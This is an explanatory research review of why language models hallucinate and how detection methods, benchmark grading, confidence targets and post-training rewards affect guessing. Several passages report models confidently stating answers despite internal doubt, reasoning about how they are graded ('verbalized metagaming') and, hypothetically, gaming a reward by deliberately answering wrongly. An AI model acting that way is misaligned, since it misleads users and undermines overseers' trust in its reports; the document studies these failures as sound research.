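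The theorems about unseen facts still hold, because they concern a different source of error. Ignorance is also still the main explanation for errors by small models, for errors about events after the training data ends, and probably for errors about most facts that only one or two documents mention. But a strong model's wrong answer about a documented subject is only weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

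Supplying a missing fact takes more training data, a larger model or a search, whereas reasoning can often recover a fact that the model already stores. Calderon and colleagues also expect better post-training to improve recall, though post-training has sometimes reduced it. When Yuan and colleagues compared base models from 2023 with versions trained further to follow instructions, the base models consistently recalled more. Mistral-7B, for example, answered 41% of the questions correctly before this training and 27% after it.

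## How a model tells what it knows from what it does not

A model that can't recall a fact can avoid stating a falsehood by declining to answer. To decline only the questions it would get wrong, it needs some signal that it is about to make a mistake. There is good evidence that many models have such a signal, but it is much less clear how reliable the signal is and how much it affects what the model says.

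### Asking the model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early tests in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using base models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, a model answered a question, and the researchers then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, P(True) was fairly well calibrated, and the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. For short answers, showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

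Models of all sizes were better at judging the answers of smaller models. This makes sense, because the wrong answers a model gives are ones it rates as plausible. The models also did badly when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice question, and even the largest chose it too rarely. A model can pick the best of several options just by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it must reject all the others, which is closer to what declining to answer requires.

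Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, the training target was the share of correct answers among 30 sampled from the model. The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model, after training on trivia alone and after training on every task listed except the maths problems.

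| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained on trivia to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, did well on new trivia questions but only slightly better than chance on story completion. On new tasks, its calibration suffered more than its ability to separate the questions it could answer from the rest. It separated them very well on arithmetic, but its confidence on new tasks was often badly off, and usually too low. Training on more varied tasks improved both calibration and separation, even on the maths problems.

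P(IK) rose when the prompt contained relevant information. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. This rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without such articles.

A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for everyone. To check, the researchers compared two models of equal size, A and B, that had learned from different text. A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only B got right. B's average was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. Each model's P(IK) therefore depended partly on what that particular model could answer, but the difference was only about six points.

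*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a more negative result about behaviour. Models, including frontier models, predicted how they would act in nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to a user's objections. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour just as well as its answers about itself, and other models' answers about themselves did at least as well. Predicting behaviour is a different task from predicting whether one can name a capital city, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's description of itself draws on information that other models lack.

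The behavior of recent models is better evidence that they have a usable signal of what they know. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions but got almost as many right as the older o4-mini, which declined hardly any. If o4-mini had declined about half of the questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen from 24% to about 12%. Unless gpt-5-thinking-mini knew much more than o4-mini, it must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

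### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers can also look for the signal inside the network. The difficulty is that each internal vector mixes many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a direction, and $a_j$ is how strongly that direction is active. For any given vector, nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. Many of the directions correspond to a recognisable concept, and researchers call them features. They can test what a feature does by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the vector while the model is running, which is known as steering.

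In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did.

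A few features in the middle layers separated known from unknown names for all four types of entity. One was active on known names, including "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on unknown names, including "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, "Turquoise Submarine", and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

Steering these features changed how often the chat version of the smaller model declined to answer 100 questions about unknown entities. Boosting the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline far fewer. Boosting the known-name feature made it decline slightly fewer and led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The boosts were large, about twice the length of the vector itself. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

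Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before the training that teaches a model to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have connected declining to a familiarity signal already in the model.

The same features influence recall, and the unknown-name feature helps switch it off. As described earlier, attention heads in the upper layers draw the answer from the vector at the subject's name. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and boosting the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a well-known name.

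The link to the model's answers about its own knowledge was much weaker. When asked whether it was sure that it knew a given player or film, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly.

A model can also know a name without knowing the answer to a particular question about it. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The best feature they found in an earlier Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but far from reliable. In ordinary text, this feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

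### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how such features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, Haiku wrote "Pickleball". But when a user asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

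When the researchers activated the known-entity features in the question about Batkin, Haiku said that he played chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply as though it were unsure. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the diagram is incomplete, though what it shows is probably right.

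It also suggests how some hallucinations arise. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku declined, answering that it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-entity features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and these suppressed the tendency to decline. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, Haiku declined the question about Karpathy too.

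The model recognised the name and so answered, but it lacked or couldn't recall the particular fact and produced something plausible instead. This fits Fan and colleagues' suggestion that a few mentions in the training data can make an obscure artwork seem familiar without supplying the answer.

A model can also answer questions about what it knows by judging whether a name is familiar, without examining its own recall. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the Anthropic circuit. A person who says "I've never heard of him" may also be relying on familiarity, but people can usually also tell when they recognize a name and recall nothing about its owner. The Karpathy example suggests that Haiku sometimes couldn't tell when this happened.

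### How far the circuit extends

Declining isn't the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025. It got 30% right, declined 19% and answered 51% wrongly. All 147 questions it declined were about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question of this kind named a year. It never declined obscure questions about earlier events, and it got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Oscar for best actor. This model appears to attempt an answer by default, and a recent date appears to trigger declining.

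Kazei could steer Qwen3-1.7B into starting every answer with the opening of a refusal, but only about a third of these answers became refusals, and in the rest the model went back to answering the question. Forcing it to begin with the same words, without changing its internal vectors, worked equally well. Steering the opposite way turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. In this model, the steering direction seems to control how an answer begins and to have little to do with the knowledge behind it.

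*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well a panel of models recognised names. Some models often replied "unknown", while others gave a confident biography for every name.

A model can also carry a clear signal that has no useful effect. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that perfectly separated questions about fake entities from questions about real ones but made the words that begin a refusal less likely. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was already set to repeat the country's name, and the part of the vector unrelated to detection was about 12 times larger than the part that flagged the country as fake.

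Developers could use the signal to build their own check, so that a system declines to answer whenever a name looks unfamiliar. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which examined a model adapted to Polish, warns that such a check makes a system decline more often on little-known subjects. People asking about a small town or a minor poet would get fewer answers. The check would also not prevent errors like the Karpathy one, where the name is familiar but the fact is missing.

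### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, needs no access to the inside of a model. It rests on the idea that a model that is making up an answer will probably make up a different one next time. The software samples ten answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. To decide whether two answers belong together, a language model checks whether each implies the other in the context of the question. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is

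$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the answers that fall into group $c$. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if they all mean different things. The full version weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but performs about equally well.

Suppose we ask a model three questions, ten times each. The table shows invented results. We calculated the entropy first by counting each different wording as a separate answer, then by grouping answers with the same meaning.

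| Question | Ten answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| An obscure person's birthday | 3 July (6), 15 June (2), 1 January (1), 9 March (1) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Author of the 1990s novel *Choke* | Chuck Palahniuk (10) | 0 | 0 |

For the birthday, the four groups contribute 0.31, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.23, which add up to 1.09. The wordings of the answers about France happen to have the same entropy, so counting wordings can't distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that is guessing. Grouping answers by meaning can, but it gives the answers about *Choke* a perfect score even though they are all wrong, because the author is Stuart Woods.

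Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models from 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal vectors. They counted every kind of error, including consistent ones that semantic entropy can't detect. Its good score therefore suggests that arbitrary answers made up a large share of these models' mistakes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

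An adapted version of the method also works on longer texts. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and measured how well these agreed with one another and with the original claim. This flagged false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

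The software raises false alarms when it groups answers too finely. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". These answers are compatible, but the year doesn't imply the exact date, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a likely confabulation.

Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch them, and that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is both wrong and confident.

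When semantic entropy works, it reveals uncertainty that no single answer shows, because neither the user nor the model has access to the other nine answers the model might have given. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but are unaware of it.

### Truth probes

A probe is meant to extract the same information from a model's internal vectors in a single pass. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and got AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on held-out examples from the same tests. Methods based on repeated sampling reached at most 0.541 in this set-up. That is far below what semantic entropy achieved in Oxford, which shows how strongly such results depend on the test.

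Probes often fail on new kinds of questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more elaborate detectors were close to random on data unlike their training data, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of a particular dataset. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison also did worse when it was trained on questions from other datasets.

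One explanation is that models have no single signal for truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction that separates right from wrong answers for each of three tests, which covered science questions, school biology and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In two of three small models, these directions were almost at right angles, so a probe fitted to one would contain almost no information about another. In the third model, they partly overlapped. A direction learned from the science questions worked on related school subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

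*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) divides the signal in another way, by its source. When a model has the relevant knowledge, the signal depends mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer. When it lacks the knowledge, as it often does for obscure subjects, the signal comes mainly from the text of the answer itself. A probe trained on well-known subjects may therefore learn to read the first kind of signal and miss the second on obscure subjects, where the probe would be most useful.

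Even a probe that works may not be detecting a model's knowledge of itself. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detected hallucinations using the internal vectors of a model that had not written the text. A probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions. Kazei tested for this by comparing each probe with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, length, topic and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the internal vectors improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points at most, which is within the noise.

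Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. Its probes beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. When Kazei applied the probes to a new dataset, they kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model did hardly any better than the small one. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers had trained it to decline questions that it answered confidently but wrongly, whereas the published reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. A comparison of three model families can't establish that this training caused the difference. If it did, developers can strengthen a model's signal by training for it, much as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(IK).

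Cheang and colleagues argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true. This fits the evidence from known-entity features and probes. If they are right, these states would be good for catching guesses about strangers' birthdays but poor for catching a mistake like the one about *Choke*, because that mistake also comes from recall. Other researchers have trained probes to answer a separate question, whether a model will take back an answer it has already given.

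### Errors made with certainty

A model may give a false answer with high certainty because it learned a falsehood, but models also do this on questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They first selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put text before each question and kept the cases in which the model answered wrongly. In one version, the text was a child's request for help with a school project. In another, it described two students taking a test and contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes.

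The researchers measured how certain the model was of its wrong answers, using the probability of the first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it. Many right answers were below it, so a system that declined to give any answer below the threshold would have withheld those too.

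These high-certainty errors don't seem to be just noise in the measure, because they recur on the same questions across the two kinds of extra text more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, Simhi and colleagues took all the questions with high-certainty errors in either version and found that 27% had them in both. For randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was under 4%. The pattern was similar in the other models, and when they used semantic entropy as the measure.

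Larger models were no better. Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion version, or slightly more so. Models trained to follow instructions were more certain of their errors than base models, which fits other evidence that post-training can harm calibration. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), found that models were highly certain of 9–43% of their errors on questions they could answer, across all the models, prompts and measures it tried.

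These percentages describe errors that researchers set out to induce, so they don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The Alice and Bob text says that guessing is better than leaving a question blank and that the students only need to pass. A model might reasonably respond to this by imitating a mediocre student. But the child's request contains nothing like that and also produced high-certainty errors.

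### Why calibration alone is not enough

Many hallucinations come with low confidence. Most of the errors that Simhi and colleagues induced fell below their confidence threshold, and semantic entropy works because wrong answers often vary between samples. If every hallucination were like this, developers could in principle solve the problem by training the model to decline below a certain level of confidence, and hallucination would be only a failure of calibrated behaviour.

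Having a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a target doesn't filter out errors it makes with certainty. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 95% confidence, and 80 are right. A developer can correct this overconfidence by lowering the model's confidence to 80%. The model is then perfectly calibrated on these answers, but 20 are still false, and they have the same confidence as the 80 right ones. If the target is 75%, the model gives all 100 answers, including the 20 hallucinations. If the target is 90%, it gives none of them, and the 80 right answers are lost.

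Rescaling confidence can't change which answers a model is most confident about. To remove the 20 false answers and keep the rest, the model needs information that separates the false answers from the true ones, such as a signal for the particular fact that doesn't depend on how familiar the name is. Otherwise, it has to get those 20 answers right, through better recall or a search.

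## How training and tests reward guessing

A signal of doubt prevents false answers only if the model has learned to act on it. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

### Why guessing beats declining

Suppose a test asks for the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in a model's training data. "I don't know" always scores 0. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so it scores 0.0027 on average. Over 365,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would score about 1,000 points more than one that always declined, but it would also give about 364,000 false answers.

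Kalai and colleagues prove in general that some guess has a higher expected score than declining to answer. The proof assumes that the grading is known to be binary but that the responses the grader will accept are not known. At least one response other than declining must be acceptable, and there are finitely many plausible ones, so at least one has a probability above zero of being accepted. Its expected score is therefore above zero, while declining scores zero. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible responses. It also holds for models with search tools, because guessing still has the higher expected score when a search finds nothing.

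Binary grading also rewards false precision. A model that only has grounds to say "sometime in autumn" gets no point for that answer, but it might get one for guessing "30 September". Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams. People learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, but developers judge models mainly by exam-like tests.

The proof shows what a test rewards, but not how a model will behave, because a benchmark score doesn't change any weights. In the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues describe an indirect link, in which developers use scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms. Neither version measures how much hallucination this causes. Benchmarks probably do put pressure on developers, but developers can resist it. For example, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was two points less accurate on SimpleQA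 than the older o4-mini.

### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks to find out how common binary grading is. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

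| Benchmark | What earns the score | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BBH | Choosing the right option or matching the answer exactly | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Giving an answer equivalent to the correct one | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Choosing the right option or giving an equivalent answer | None |
| SWE-bench | Writing a patch that passes the tests | None |
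| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | None |
| WildBench | Satisfying a language model that grades from 1 to 10 | Some |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading. The exception, WildBench, consists of real requests from users, and its grading guide gives little more credit for expressing doubt. A response that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a response that contains hallucinations.

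Language models also grade some of the answers in the binary tests, and they sometimes mark long, incorrect solutions as correct. A bluff is then more likely to earn the point than to be right.

The survey is small, and not all of its tests concern facts. One IFEval task, for instance, is to write a summary of at least 300 words without using commas. HELM contains hundreds of other tests, some of which give credit for expressing uncertainty. In BBQ, a test of social bias, "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions, such as which of two people seen fleeing an explosion planted the bomb. But Kalai and colleagues chose the ten tests for their influence, and developers report them prominently.

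Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models in 2025. Calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero, because its confidence would match its accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help. They note that one extra test can stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word hardly affects its other scores. But declining to answer lowers a model's score on nearly every major benchmark, and these losses easily outweigh the gain from a single test that rewards it.

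### Confidence targets

Their solution is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

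This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering has a better expected score than declining only when the model's confidence is above the target. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2, but the *Nature* version has 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to decline.

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 95% confidence | At 60% | For a random birthday |
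|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | −3.00 | −8.97 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Jackson and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the target in every question and using it in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where developers already compete.

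Stating the confidence target in the question matters because developers must otherwise choose how cautious to make a model without knowing the penalty for wrong answers. A cautious model will outscore one that guesses freely if the test deducts 9 points for each wrong answer, but not if it deducts nothing. When the question states the penalty, a model can adjust how readily it guesses, so one model can be the best at every target.

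The *Nature* version calls such tests "open rubrics" and usually describes them as giving credit for declining. A right answer earns 1, declining earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. This only shifts and rescales the scores, so the best decision is the same.

### What four models did when told the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models from 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives results per 100 questions when the question didn't mention scoring. The wrong-answer counts follow from the published accuracy and net scores.

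| | Right, without safeguard | Right, with it | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the safeguard removed 30 wrong answers but also seven right ones. Most people would accept that tradeoff, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. If each wrong answer loses a point, all four score higher with the safeguard.

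Telling the models about the penalty improved their scores even without the safeguard. When the question stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5's right answers minus its wrong ones rose from 5 to 18 per 100 questions, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed always to make its best guess. If it answered every question under that instruction, about a quarter of the answers it had been withholding were right, so declining those questions improves its score only if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.4 points.

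At penalties of 3 and 9 points, though, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The models declined to answer more often as the target rose, but not nearly often enough. The 2025 paper left open whether existing models are behaviorally calibrated, and these four weren't at high targets.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps when there is no penalty. That result is less meaningful than it looks because they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

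### How post-training changes calibration

Benchmarks influence a model indirectly, while the rewards used in post-training change its weights. In the standard historical example, reinforcement learning made GPT-4 less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the evidence makes option B 60% likely to be right and option C 40% likely. In pretraining, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives B exactly 60%. Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks B with probability $q$, its expected reward is

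$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = 1$, so training pushes the model toward picking B every time. This is sensible if the model has to answer, but its output probabilities no longer reflect the 40% chance that B is wrong. GPT-4's actual rewards were more complicated, but any reward for the single best answer has the same effect.

According to the theorem, calibrated base models must hallucinate, but whether losing calibration reduces hallucination depends on how the model loses it. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated as a model of text, because it should decline to answer far more often than people do when they write. A model that becomes more certain of its guesses also loses calibration, but it gives just as many false answers.

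### Training on facts the model did not know

Developers often begin post-training by fine-tuning a model on example answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the examples contain facts the model hasn't learned. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, simple fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first, but the rate later rises.

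Fine-tuning examples may teach a model to guess as well as teach it facts. If an example gives an obscure person's birthday and the base model has no information about that person, the model can match the example only by stating a date that nothing in its weights supports. After enough of these examples, it may state unsupported dates for other people too. One remedy is to find out first what the base model knows, and to write "I don't know" as the example answer for everything else. Llama 3's developers similarly trained it to decline questions that it answered confidently but wrongly.

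Reinforcement learning can also teach models to guess. To train a model to reason, developers commonly have a program check its final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) says that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses such a binary reward. The benchmarks grade answers by the same rule, but the rule affects a model much more directly when it is used in training.

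*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes how a model trained this way may invent a missing condition to answer a problem that lacks necessary information. Song and colleagues named this the "hallucination tax". If a word problem leaves out the price of an apple, for example, the model might assume one. *Abstain-R1* instead rewards the model for declining such a problem, and adds a further reward for correctly explaining what is missing.

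### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that became the best-known example of this concern. OpenAI described the models and its tests of them in a document called a system card (OpenAI, 2025). The card compares their results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts, with those of the older o1.

OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly. The table gives figures per 100 questions and also shows wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly.

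| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as share of not right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 30% | 31 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 80% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 75% | −12 |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. But o3 knew more than o1 and still gave about twice as many wrong answers. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong, but said that more research was needed to understand the cause. Compared with o1, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. It therefore ranks first on accuracy, but falls behind o1 if each wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds.

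One would expect this pattern from training that rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, but the card doesn't establish that as the cause. It says OpenAI trained the models with large-scale reinforcement learning, but not how the rewards treated wrong answers to factual questions. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, and o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong.

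### System cards in 2026

Models now store much more knowledge, but some still answer more readily than their predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a net score of 0.57 on the public questions of *AA-Omniscience*, or 57 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, so its net score was about the same.

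If the net score hardly changed, about half of the additional answers must have been right. A user who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one should be indifferent between the two models. With a confidence target of 75%, the additional answers would lose an average of one point each.

Results in other Anthropic cards are mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But in testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In these cases the model gave the answer despite having a signal of doubt, so improving the signal alone wouldn't fix the problem.

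The largest models differ in how often they answer wrongly instead of declining. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* but 15th for how rarely it does this. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate in the December 2026 standings. Developers can therefore train a current model to decline, and they evidently differ in how often they want it to.

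OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "verbalized metagaming", a related behaviour in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. This makes the comparison with students more literal, because a model that works out during training that wrong answers are not penalised has a reason to guess. However, metagaming alone doesn't show that this is why models guess.

### Rewarding honest confidence

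If binary rewards encourage guessing, one remedy is to change the reward. Damani and colleagues trained a model to give an answer together with a stated confidence, and rewarded both. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 60%, the expected reward is 0.36, the highest possible for that answer. In general, the best stated confidence is the true probability $p$, and the expected reward is then

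$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

This second property isn't guaranteed. A model might avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the Brier score that earns 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success. But if the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining replaces the squared term, an honest 50% answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer earns more. The logarithmic penalty fails because it has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a similar reward works with any bounded penalty that, like the Brier score, is lowest on average when the stated confidence is the true probability.

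They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. The table also gives averages over six other tests. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

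| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the binary reward got 37% of the questions wrong and had a calibration error of 37 points, which is what we would see if it always claimed to be 100% confident. Its AUROC of 0.50 means that its stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

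The rise in AUROC is the more important result, because rescaling a model's confidence can't improve it. Training the model to reason about its doubt made its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A separate classifier trained to judge the binary-reward model's answers did almost as well on the training task, with an AUROC of 0.66, but reached only 0.58 on the other tests. It also required running a second large model.

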